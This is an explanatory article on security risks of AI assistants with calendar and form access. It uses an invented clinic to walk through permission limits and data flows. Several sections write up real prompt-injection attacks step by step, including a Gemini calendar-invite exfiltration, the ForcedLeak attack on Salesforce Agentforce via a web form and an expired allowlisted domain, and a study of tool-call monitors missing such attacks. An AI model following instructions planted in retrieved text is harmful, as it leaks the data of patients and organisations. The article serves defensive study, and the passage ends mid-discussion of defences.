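# Security risks of bounded AI assistants with access to calendars, forms and personal data

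## What a bounded AI assistant is and which limits it has

A bounded AI assistant is a program, built around a language model, that can use only a short, fixed list of tools and data sources. It might read a calendar, create an event or fill in a form. General agents can also open a browser, run code and sign in to websites on a person's behalf. The short list gives some protection, since an assistant without a delete tool cannot delete a file, but security still depends heavily on what the available tools allow. A bounded assistant works on private data, usually acts with the access rights of the person who connected it, and gets much of the text it reads from strangers.

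The large AI companies all offer assistants of this sort, usually as one feature of a broader product. Gemini Apps can create, find, edit and cancel events in a connected calendar but cannot invite people to them, according to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a worker's emails, chats and documents. ChatGPT connects to Outlook and Google accounts through add-ons that OpenAI calls apps, some of which come from outside companies. The app from the scheduling company Calendly can check availability, create scheduling links, update event types, and book or cancel meetings, according to Calendly's *The Calendly app in ChatGPT is here* (hilaryyeg, 2026). As of June 2026, the calendar connector for Anthropic's Claude could only read events. OpenAI's "dots", launched in September 2026, fall well outside the category. Each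 dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

These limits change over time. In November 2024, Gemini in Gmail could create an event but could not add guests or find times when other people were free (Google, 2024). By September 2026, Gemini could find open times, schedule meetings with colleagues and send email from several of Google's office programs (Google, *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace*, 2026). Claude's Gmail connector became able to send messages in August 2026 (Tom's Guide, *Claude can now send Gmail emails*). "Bounded" therefore describes an assistant's configuration at a particular date, which an update can change.

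### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a medical clinic gives its staff an assistant that can read staff calendars and patients' pre-visit intake forms, create calendar events with guests, and submit a booking form to outside clinics. It cannot email, browse the web or delete anything. A receptionist asks it to book a knee scan for a new patient at a partner clinic and add a follow-up with the physician to next week's calendar.

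Before the model answers, ordinary software automatically fetches emails, events or files and adds them to the text the model reads. This step is called retrieval. Here the software fetches the patient's intake form and the physician's calendar for the coming week. Microsoft uses the term "grounding" for connecting a prompt to such material. According to Microsoft, Copilot first grounds the user's prompt using Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to a customer's emails, chats and documents, and then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model.

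The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the receptionist's request, the intake form and the calendar entries into a single text, which the model processes as a whole. Markers show where the user's words end and a fetched document begins, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight. Training makes this likely but does not guarantee it, and no hard barrier separates the receptionist's request from a sentence that a patient typed into the "other remarks" box.

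The model may then answer in words or issue a tool call, which is a structured request with parameters the model fills in. For the follow-up appointment, the tool call would contain the name of the event tool, a title, a start and end time, a list of guests and a description. The model has no direct access to the calendar. A separate, ordinary program checks that the tool is on the list and that the parameters have the right form, may ask the receptionist to confirm, and passes the request to the calendar service. The result, whether a confirmation or an error, is added to the sequence, and the model runs again until it issues no more tool calls.

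The cycle can also start without a person at the keyboard. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that run whenever a connected app receives a matching event, such as a new Gmail message. The sender of the message then determines when the assistant runs and supplies part of what it reads. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, these tasks are off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to use them with protected health information.

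### Four kinds of limit

An assistant can have limits on the data it can read, the actions it can take, where its output can go, and what it can do without a person's approval. These limits are separate, so tightening one does not tighten the others, even though people commonly call them all "permissions".

A limit on data determines which mailboxes, calendars or files the assistant can use. The usual rule is that it can read whatever its user can read. Copilot follows this rule, and so does ChatGPT with an individually connected Google account, according to OpenAI's guidance for administrators. Under this rule, a receptionist who can't open the payroll folder can't use the assistant to open it either. But if the receptionist can open every intake form, so can the assistant, even for a request about one patient. The rule also doesn't control who wrote the text in those files or what the assistant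 does with the text afterwards. Copies of the data can remain after access ends. ChatGPT's memory feature may retain details from a connected Google app, and disconnecting the app does not automatically delete saved memories or old chats.

A limit on actions determines which tool calls the software will carry out. In a company's ChatGPT workspace, an administrator controls which Outlook actions are available, and OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* states that a permission granted at Microsoft does not by itself enable them. Such a limit does not restrict the content of a permitted action. The model can write anything in an event's title and description, which are open text fields. The limit also does not restrict side effects. Google cautions that users cannot undo some consequences of a Gemini action, such as the email that guests receive when an event changes. The calendar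 service sends this email, so the assistant can trigger it without an email tool.

Limits on destinations control where data can go, usually through an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions a system permits. For example, Anthropic says that when an administrator adds a shared Google connector for Claude, the setup creates an allowed-websites rule for the Google addresses the connector uses. Such an allowlist does not restrict what data goes to a permitted address or who can collect it there, and Google's servers hold the calendars and documents of many unrelated people. Security researchers call any route by which private data can reach an outsider an exfiltration channel, even if nobody intended it for sending data. Web search can be one. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use information from connected apps to shape its search queries, so it could send out a detail from a private file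 in a query.

The underlying problem is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it confinement, which means letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. Separate limits on which data the program can access and where it can send data do not achieve this, because neither limit takes account of the other. Confinement requires information-flow control, in which ordinary code enforces rules about which data may reach which destination.

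An approval prompt asks the user to confirm an action before the assistant takes it. Gemini shows a preview card before it sends an email or schedules a meeting. Claude's Google connectors require approval for each action by default, but in Auto mode actions can run without a prompt unless an automated check flags them, according to Anthropic. Depending on the app and account, OpenAI offers ChatGPT settings that prompt the user every time, or that allow reading, low-risk actions or all supported actions without a prompt. Changing the setting affects when ChatGPT prompts the user but leaves the app's access unchanged.

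How well an approval prompt protects users depends on how carefully they read it, and a single approval can cover a great deal. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a user approves a dot's use of a saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in to that site until the session expires.

Suppose the clinic has set all four limits with some care. The assistant can read only calendars and intake forms, and it can write only events and booking forms. Booking forms go only to partner clinics on an allowlist, and staff must confirm each one. But the guest field of a calendar event accepts any email address, and events need no confirmation, because the clinic's manager thought them harmless.

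### Whose authority the assistant uses

Most AI assistants open a calendar through delegated access, which means they act with the rights of the user who connected them. The connection commonly uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service access an account at another without learning the password. The user signs in at Google or Microsoft, reviews the permissions that the assistant's maker requests, and accepts. Google or Microsoft then issues an access token, a stored credential that the assistant's software presents with each later request. The calendar service can check that the token is valid and covers the action, but it cannot check whether the user wanted the action.

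Each token has a permission scope, the set of data and actions that the grant covers, and scopes are often much coarser than tool lists. OpenAI lists gmail.modify and calendar.events among the scopes that its Google apps request. The Gmail scope covers the whole mailbox and cannot be restricted to one patient's correspondence. For the Outlook apps, an administrator can choose in ChatGPT which permissions to request, but must then accept or cancel the whole request on Microsoft's confirmation screen. The Outlook apps also list offline_access, a Microsoft permission that lets software renew its access while the user is away. A short tool list limits what the assistant can do with a token, but the token still permits everything in its scope.

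Some products give the assistant its own account. Claude's shared Google connector works this way, and Anthropic advises customers to create a dedicated account, which has no access until someone shares particular folders and calendars with it. This keeps an employee's whole mailbox out of the assistant's reach. But anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read anything the shared account can access, so the clinic would have to share only what it would let the least trusted member of the channel read.

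Anthropic's advice applies least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In a page reproduced in Levchenko's *CSE 127* (2017), they explain that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when possible misuse is investigated. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises plugin developers to follow the same rule and to assume that they will receive malicious inputs.

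The rule is harder to apply to an assistant than to older software, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask the assistant to do. A payroll program does the same work every month, but the receptionist may ask the assistant about one patient at nine o'clock and about staff holidays at ten. The clinic therefore gives the assistant beforehand all the access that any of those requests might need.

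Limiting an assistant's permissions is not enough if an outsider can direct how the assistant uses them. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to the file because it had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

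Every check in the story worked as intended. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's and its own, which it could not keep apart. Blocking the billing file by name would have solved little, because the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a ticket the user supplied, and the user had none for the billing file.

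The clinic's assistant is in much the same position as that compiler, because it holds a staff member's authority and takes in material from people who have none. But the compiler took the user's file name through one known field, and an engineer could point to the line of code that used it. A patient can influence a language model through any sentence in an intake form, and the model receives that sentence in the same sequence of text as the receptionist's request.

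### Appropriate and inappropriate flows of information

Access rules settle whether an account may open a record. They do not settle whether an allergy belongs in the title of a calendar event that thirty colleagues can see. For that question, researchers often turn to contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, introduced the idea to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where older theories of privacy gave unsatisfying answers. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out five parameters that a complete norm must specify:

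- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the constraint under which the information passes, such as confidentiality.

On this account, privacy is different from secrecy. A patient loses no privacy by describing a painful knee to a clinic, or when the clinic passes the description to the radiologist who will scan it. But if the assistant also copies the patient's antidepressant prescription into the booking form, the flow breaks the norm because the type of information has changed, even though the subject, sender and recipient are the same. None of the access rules would catch this, because the receptionist is allowed to read the form, the booking tool is on the list and the imaging clinic is on the allowlist. The receptionist could notice the prescription at the approval prompt, but only by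 reading the whole form.

The four kinds of limit only partly cover the five parameters of contextual integrity. A destination limit restricts recipients, and a data limit restricts types of information very roughly, by folder or mailbox. Neither can express a transmission principle such as "for this treatment only". A developer cannot simply look up the missing rules, because norms may be implicit, and they vary over time and between cultures, as Nissenbaum notes.

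### Routes to harm

Harm can reach the clinic through an outsider's text, the assistant's own misjudgement, or a stolen credential. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an invitation or form field, and the assistant follows them. The attacker doesn't type anything into the assistant directly, because the assistant retrieves the text. The attack is called zero-click if the victim only has to use the assistant as usual. The clinic's intake form invites strangers to send text to the assistant every day.

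An assistant can misjudge a situation even when no one is attacking it. Google warns that Gemini Apps can hallucinate, or produce false statements, and Microsoft tells Copilot users to confirm critical details before they share or act on them. Users can still do this when the output appears in a chat window, but it is too late once the assistant has put a diagnosis in an event title and the calendar service has notified the guests.

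A thief with a copy of the access token can use the calendar service directly. This bypasses the tool list and approval prompts, which are part of the assistant's software, so only the token's scope limits what the thief can do. An attacker may also use planted text to get the credential. The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the company Salt Security did this to the agent Manus with one email.

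Overtrust, which is relying on a system more than its reliability or limits justify, makes all of this worse. The clinic's manager did not require approval for calendar events because they seemed harmless, so an instruction hidden in an intake form could add an outside guest to an event without anyone's consent. A receptionist who has confirmed two hundred correct bookings may not read the next one closely. An organisation that thinks of its assistant as a scheduling tool sees little reason to monitor the token, even though it gives access to every calendar that the member of staff can open.

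## How a few narrow permissions add up to wide reach

Each permission the clinic gave its assistant looks narrow, but together they can leak private data. An assistant that could only read calendars couldn't show them to outsiders, and one that could only create events would have no patient data to put in them. With both permissions, it could copy private data into an event that outsiders can see. A simple graph shows such paths, which a tool list doesn't. The graph has private sources on one side, places outsiders can see on the other, and an arrow for every way data could travel between them.

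### Counting the flows

The clinic's assistant has two sources, staff calendars and intake forms, and two exits, calendar events with guests and booking forms. Because the model can copy anything it reads into whatever it writes, there are four possible flows, of which the receptionist's request needs two:

- intake form to booking form: needed, because the partner clinic must know whom it is scanning and why;
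- calendar to event: needed, because the follow-up has to fit the physician's free time;
- intake form to event: not needed, and it could show a diagnosis to every guest;
- calendar to booking form: not needed, and it could give the partner clinic the names of other patients with appointments that week.

The clinic can't remove the unneeded flows by withdrawing a permission, because each permission also serves a flow that the job requires. Each of the four permissions satisfies least privilege on its own, but half the flows they create are unneeded.

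Both sources also accept text from outsiders. Patients type into the intake form, and a stranger who knows a physician's email address can often place an invitation on the physician's calendar. Text planted in either source may cause the model to move data along any of the four flows, including those that carry data from the other source. For example, a sentence in one patient's form could direct the assistant to copy out the physician's calendar. With two places to plant text and four flows, an attacker has eight routes to try.

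An assistant with *m* sources and *n* exits has *m* × *n* possible flows. Suppose the clinic now connects a mailbox so that the assistant can email appointment reminders. The connector both reads and sends mail, so it adds a source and an exit, and the number of flows rises from four to nine. Reminders need only one of the five new flows, from the calendar to an email. Strangers can write to the mailbox too, so an attacker now has three places to plant text and, with nine flows for each, 27 routes. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, also warns that the attack surface grows as agents gain tools and outside data sources.

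The count helps find flows but does not measure risk, because some flows are more dangerous than others. Booking forms go only to partner clinics, while the guest field accepts any email address. The count also leaves out flows with more than one step. A calendar is both an exit and a source, so the assistant may later read what it writes there. Even if the software opened only one patient's form per request, a detail that the assistant put in an event on Monday could end up in another patient's booking on Tuesday.

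### Why parameters matter more than the tool's name

A "create event" tool can work much like email, because the event's guest list specifies a recipient and its description can hold any message. Without the guest list, a tool of the same name can only change a calendar, as in Gemini Apps. A reviewer therefore has to check which fields take free text, which fields specify a recipient, and where the values come from.

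Zhang and Jiang (2026) met this problem in *Owner-Harm* when they tested Nous, their system for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. Nous caught all 176 harmful cases in AgentHarm, a benchmark in which people ask an agent for help with crimes such as fraud and hacking, but only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Nous's fixed rules looked for things like shell commands and suspicious file paths. The AgentDojo attacks used tools that an office assistant routinely uses, such as send_money, send_email and update_calendar, and a payment to a thief differs from any other payment only in its recipient. Zhang and Jiang conclude that replacing lists of forbidden tool names with checks on parameters would do more than any other single change to make such a system work across different sets of tools.

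A checker still needs context to judge a tool call's parameters. An outside address in the guest field is correct if the receptionist asked to invite that person, but a leak if the address came from a sentence in an intake form. Zhang and Jiang also tried an ordinary language model as the checker. It caught 59% of the AgentDojo attacks when given a description of the task, but about 8% when given only the tool's name and parameters. The 59% figure overstates the model's ability because the description put the attacker's goal in words instead of showing the resulting tool call, and a working monitor would rarely get that. The 8% figure comes from a pilot with 12 attacks. Adding the user's request to Nous's input was not enough either, and detection fell to 8% in a pilot of the same size. Zhang and Jiang explain that a checker must compare the request with the action point by point, and Nous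 had no step for doing this.

### The lethal trifecta and what it misses

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one system. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control. If a system has all three properties, an attacker can plant text that tricks it into fetching private data and sending it out.

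The rule applies to the whole system, which no single toolmaker controls. Willison worries in particular about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into assistants, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. He lists data-theft flaws in companies' own products, nearly all of which the companies promptly fixed, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They cannot do that for a combination of tools that the user has put together.

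A single tool can also complete the trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues, which anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes. The clinic's calendar access also combines all three elements, with confidential appointments, invitations from strangers, and a guest list through which information can be sent out. The trifecta would therefore remain complete even if the clinic removed both the intake forms and the booking forms.

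The trifecta works well as a test for data theft by an outsider, who needs private data to steal, outside text to steer the model, and a way to send the data out. It is not a general test of safety, because an assistant can pass it and still do harm. If the clinic's assistant could not see any patient data and only turned strangers' messages into appointments, it would have no secrets to leak, but a planted sentence could still fill a physician's week with false bookings while real patients wait. An attacker could corrupt records in the same way. For either attack, the attacker needs only outside text and a tool that can change something.

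Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to cover this, defining it as the ability to "change state or communicate externally", where changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because the trifecta had left out attacks of this kind. But the diagram in Meta's post marked every pair of properties as "safe", and in a later addition Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. He records that Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". That wording is more accurate, though it loses the appeal of a rule that treats any two properties as safe.

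Other pairs cause harm too. With private data and an exit, the assistant can put a diagnosis in an event title even when no attacker is involved. With outside text and private data, it can mislead the receptionist, for instance if a planted sentence makes it report that a patient has no allergies. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, which is hard to accept for a clinic. Some errors can happen without an attacker or an exit. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives the example of a user asking an assistant to update Customer A's contact details, where a careless prompt could lead it to change the wrong record.

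### How scope grows unnoticed

OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, calls the general problem excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever the cause of that output. OWASP names three root causes: a tool can do more than the job requires (excessive functionality), the account the tool uses can access more than it should (excessive permissions), and nobody checks high-impact actions (excessive autonomy). The clinic has some of each, because the guest field accepts any address, the token covers every calendar the receptionist can open, and events need no confirmation.

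The causes in OWASP's examples are ordinary. A developer wants an assistant to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. A team tries a plugin, chooses a better one, and leaves the first connected. An extension that only reads from a database signs in with an account that can also change and erase its contents. In each case the extra access comes bundled, because permission categories and ready-made tools are broader than the jobs they are used for. Updates can have the same effect. An organisation that had adopted Claude's Gmail connector for reading mail had to consider a new way data might leave once the connector could also send mail.

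An assistant with delegated access also inherits every permission its user has collected over the years. A receptionist who once covered for a colleague in billing may still have access to the billing calendar and have forgotten about it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, points out that if planted text takes over the assistant, the assistant acts with the user's privileges. Those include any the user has forgotten.

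Assistants make it easier to find files and calendars that people have shared too widely. Suppose a manager shared a calendar with the whole clinic years ago, and it now contains entries about disciplinary meetings. Any employee could have opened it, but few knew it existed, which gave the entries some protection. Retrieval searches whatever the user is allowed to read, so an innocent question about free meeting times can bring those entries into the model's text, even though the access rules haven't changed. OWASP describes a worse arrangement, in which an extension meant to serve one user connects through a privileged account that can open everybody's files, so even the user's own access limits no longer apply.

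Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP still names the same three causes. A vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and incidents from public vulnerability databases count for the rest. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. Excessive agency ranked high in both the vote and the incidents. But public databases are incomplete, and OWASP argues that they understate prompt injection because defenders work so hard to stop it. The ranking is decent evidence that over-equipped assistants cause real damage, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

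The clinic could use OWASP's three causes to identify its open guest field as a problem. They are less help with the flow of data from intake forms to events, which would remain even if only staff could be guests, because the assistant needs access to both to do its job. OWASP's separate list for agents is more relevant to that flow. According to Microsoft's summary, the list includes the misuse of legitimate tools through "unsafe chaining".

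### One edit permission in Google's agent platform

A permission can also reach further than its label suggests because of infrastructure that the customer never sees. In *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), the security company Varonis described such a case in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that businesses use to build chatbots for customer support, finance and health care. The permission dialogflow.playbooks.update lets a developer edit a chatbot's script, and a company could grant it for one chatbot only. The script could include Code Blocks, short programs that run during a conversation. Google ran the Code Blocks of every chatbot in a customer's project in one shared environment.

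Code from one chatbot could alter the software that ran Code Blocks for every chatbot in the project that used them. Someone with edit rights on a single chatbot could therefore read the others' conversations and make those chatbots ask users for their passwords. Google's logs did not record the change to the software. The shared environment also had open internet access and sat outside the network boundary that Google's customers could set up to keep their data in.

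Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Google said it knew of no customer compromise, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). The attacker had to have the edit permission already, as an insider or through a hijacked developer account. The attack did not involve fooling a language model, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so the case is not evidence about planted text. It shows that permission to edit one chatbot gave control over many, because of a shared component that appeared on no permission list. If a clinic had built its assistant this way, shortening the tool list would not have closed the gap.

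This kind of gap had appeared on Google's platforms before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of vulnerabilities, describes how developers who could edit a Dialogflow chatbot's connections to other services could extend their access from that chatbot to the whole project. Google fixed that flaw in February 2025. The security company Tenable found that some Dialogflow tools ran under a Google service identity with broad rights, so a person allowed to edit tools could start other cloud programs they had no permission to use. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, took over a single service agent on Vertex AI, another Google platform. A service agent is the identity under which the platform acts, and this one's default permissions let the researchers reach data in a customer's project. Google responded by documenting more explicitly how Vertex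 AI uses accounts and agents.

### Which harms stay open to a limited tool

Zhang and Jiang study how an agent can harm its owner, the organisation that deploys it, gives it access and is responsible for what it does. Most safety tests instead check whether an agent will help its user harm someone else. Zhang and Jiang sort harm to the owner into eight categories, which the table below applies to the clinic.

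| Category | What it covers | The clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Giving away passwords, keys or access tokens | Possible where staff keep passwords or meeting passcodes in calendar entries |
| Infrastructure exposure | Revealing or misconfiguring networks and servers | Cannot change settings, but could reveal details from a calendar entry |
| Privacy exposure | Sending personal or confidential data to the wrong people | Open, through events and booking forms |
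| Inner circle leak | Revealing client lists, partnerships or plans | Open, because calendars show who is meeting whom |
| Asset destruction | Irreversibly deleting or corrupting data | Cannot delete, but can add false events that staff must find and remove |
| Exfiltration via tools | Using permitted tools as hidden routes for data | Open, through an event's guest list and description |
| Hijacking | Giving an attacker lasting control of the agent | Partly open, because planted text copied into an event may steer later requests |
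| Unauthorised autonomy | Taking consequential actions without the required approval | Closed for booking forms, which need confirmation, but events have no such check |

The short tool list protects most against destruction and misconfiguration and least against disclosure, which requires only the ability to read and write. An assistant that could do neither would be useless. Nous was also weak at catching misuse of permitted tools. On 300 harmful scenarios that Zhang and Jiang wrote themselves, the full system caught every case of privacy exposure but only 57% of exfiltration via tools, the lowest rate of the eight categories. They call these results diagnostic rather than independent evidence because they built the test after tuning Nous and one person labelled all the scenarios.

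The categories are more useful as a checklist than as a record of what agents have done. Zhang and Jiang give a real case for four of the eight and only a "pattern" for the others. Their pattern for the inner circle leak is Samsung employees pasting source code into ChatGPT, which was a decision by people, not an agent. Their definition also counts harm only when the owner ends up worse off. If a clinic's assistant revealed a patient's diagnosis and the clinic didn't suffer for it, the definition would not count the harm to the patient.

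### What the clinic's assistant cannot do

Even if an attacker controlled everything the clinic's model writes, the assistant could not delete a patient's record, pay an invoice, change a password, run a program or sign in to a website, because the software that carries out tool calls has no tool for any of these. It could not alter a laboratory result, because it has no connection to the laboratory's system. It could not send a booking form to a clinic outside the allowlist, or submit one that the receptionist had refused to confirm. Nine of AgentDojo's 27 attacks are set in banking. By Zhang and Jiang's count, eight of these are unauthorised transfers and one is a password change, so none could succeed against the clinic.

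Leaving out a tool offers a different kind of protection from a filter that looks for malicious instructions. Willison notes that sellers of such filters tend to claim they catch about 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. No wording can make an assistant use a tool it does not have. Meta makes a similar case for its own rule, saying that following it reduces the severity of risks "deterministically".

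The protection depends on the software around the model, as the Dialogflow flaw showed, and it does not restrict a thief who has the access token. It also limits the kind of damage more strictly than the amount. Using only its permitted actions, the clinic's assistant could still copy a week of staff calendars and every intake form it can open into the description of one event, then invite a stranger to it. If the software opened only the form of the patient named in the request, the same attack would expose that patient's form and whatever the calendars contained about other patients.

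## How text in invitations and forms can take over the assistant

An attacker can use the clinic's tools without an account there. They put an instruction for the assistant into a calendar or an intake form, then wait for a member of staff to ask a question that makes the assistant read it. Researchers have done this to commercial assistants from Google, Salesforce and Microsoft, each time through an ordinary invitation or form.

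### A calendar invitation to a Gemini user

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack on Gemini's Google Calendar assistant. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), the researchers created an event, wrote instructions in its description and invited the target. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether Saturday was free. To answer, Gemini loaded the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of the relevant events, so the model received the planted instructions along with the question. It summarised the target's meetings on a chosen day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It then replied that the time slot was free.

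The researchers could read the summary because the new event was visible to them under many companies' calendar settings. The attack needed no email tool or guest list. A tool that only adds events to the user's own calendar can still disclose data if other people can see that calendar, and the assistant's tool list doesn't show who can see it. An attacker who couldn't see the calendar would have needed another way to collect the summary, so the danger depends partly on how a company shares its calendars.

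This was a zero-click attack, since the target only used the assistant as usual and got a normal-looking reply. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, called the planted text "syntactically innocuous", meaning that a user could plausibly have typed the same request. Conventional security filters search for suspicious patterns, such as fragments of database commands, and a request to summarise meetings contains none. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

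Google had already dealt with a similar attack the year before. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against assistants based on Gemini and rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical risks to users. These ratings are the researchers' own and do not count real incidents. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the researchers hid instructions in a calendar event's title, and Gemini read them when the user asked about the day's events. The results ranged from stolen email to control of smart-home devices, though a bounded calendar assistant would have no tool for the latter. Google said it had fixed that flaw, but Android Authority points out that Miggo later got instructions through in another invitation.

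### A public sales form at Salesforce

Companies use Agentforce, a Salesforce platform, to build agents that work on their customer records. Some of those records come from Web-to-Lead, a feature for publishing a form that potential customers, or "leads", fill in at a conference or during a marketing campaign. Anyone can submit the form, and Salesforce saves each entry in the company's customer database. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which is far more than a sales enquiry needs.

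In September 2025 the company Noma Security published an attack through this form, which it named ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) describes five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the new lead, as employees do every day.
3. The agent retrieves the entry and carries out both the employee's request and the planted instructions.
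4. The agent searches the customer database for information about other leads.
5. The agent puts the results into the web address of an image, and the request for that image carries the data to the attacker's server.

In Noma's demonstration, the planted text mixed harmless requests with a request for the leads' email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

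Salesforce had a safeguard that should have stopped the last step, sending the data out. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that a browser rule restricted where the page could load images from. But the allowlist still contained a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered it, a purchase that could cost as little as $5, and the browser then sent the data there because the rule permitted it.

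An allowlist's protection depends on who controls the destinations it names. The clinic's list of partner clinics has the same weakness. If a partner closed and let its web domain expire, whoever bought the domain could receive patients' booking forms until someone removed the entry. The approval prompt would not help much, because the receptionist would see a familiar clinic's name.

ForcedLeak received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September, more than two weeks before the flaw became public, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began checking the addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones. The company described this as protection "after a successful prompt injection", meaning that itblocks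 one way for data to leave in cases where planted text still steers the model.

Later research supported that assumption. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two more attacks through forms, which the company Capsule Security published in April 2026. One again used a public lead form in Agentforce, but the agent returned the customer data by email, which a check on web addresses in its output would not necessarily cover. The other used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, to get an agent built with Copilot Studio to email customer data to an outsider. That flaw had a severity score of 7.5. Microsoft and Salesforce both patched their products, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents.

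When ForcedLeak became public, Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that such flaws are "endemic" to agents that rely on retrieval, and predicted that more would appear in popular products. Aim Labs, which had earlier found a similar chain of weaknesses in Microsoft Copilot, has an interest in saying so, but the attacks that Miggo and Capsule published in 2026 confirmed his prediction.

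### Why the model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database will run it. The standard remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. A language model has no such separation, because everything it reads arrives as a single text.

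A second channel would not solve the whole problem, because users often want the assistant to act on instructions in a document. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. That instruction is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the assistant to follow the document. The clinic's intake forms contain many instructions of this kind, such as a request for afternoon appointments only, and an assistant that ignored them all would be of little use to the receptionist.

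Some harmful text contains no instruction. For example, someone may email a request for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the statement is true, and the assistant cannot tell that from the wording or from a marker around the email.

### What training and filters do under pressure

Developers have several ways to make a model less likely to follow instructions in retrieved text. The easiest is to change the prompt. Spotlighting marks or transforms the retrieved text so that the model can recognise it as outside material. "Prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model on that request.

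Training changes the assistant's model itself. Developers show the model many documents with planted instructions and adjust it to prefer responses that ignore them. Researchers made Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, this way. A filter is a separate and usually much smaller model, so adding one leaves the assistant's model unchanged. It learns from a mixture of harmless text and known attacks to classify incoming text as safe or unsafe.

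Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against such attackers. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In one method, a language model wrote attack texts, a program tried them on the defended system and scored the results, and the model then revised the most promising texts.

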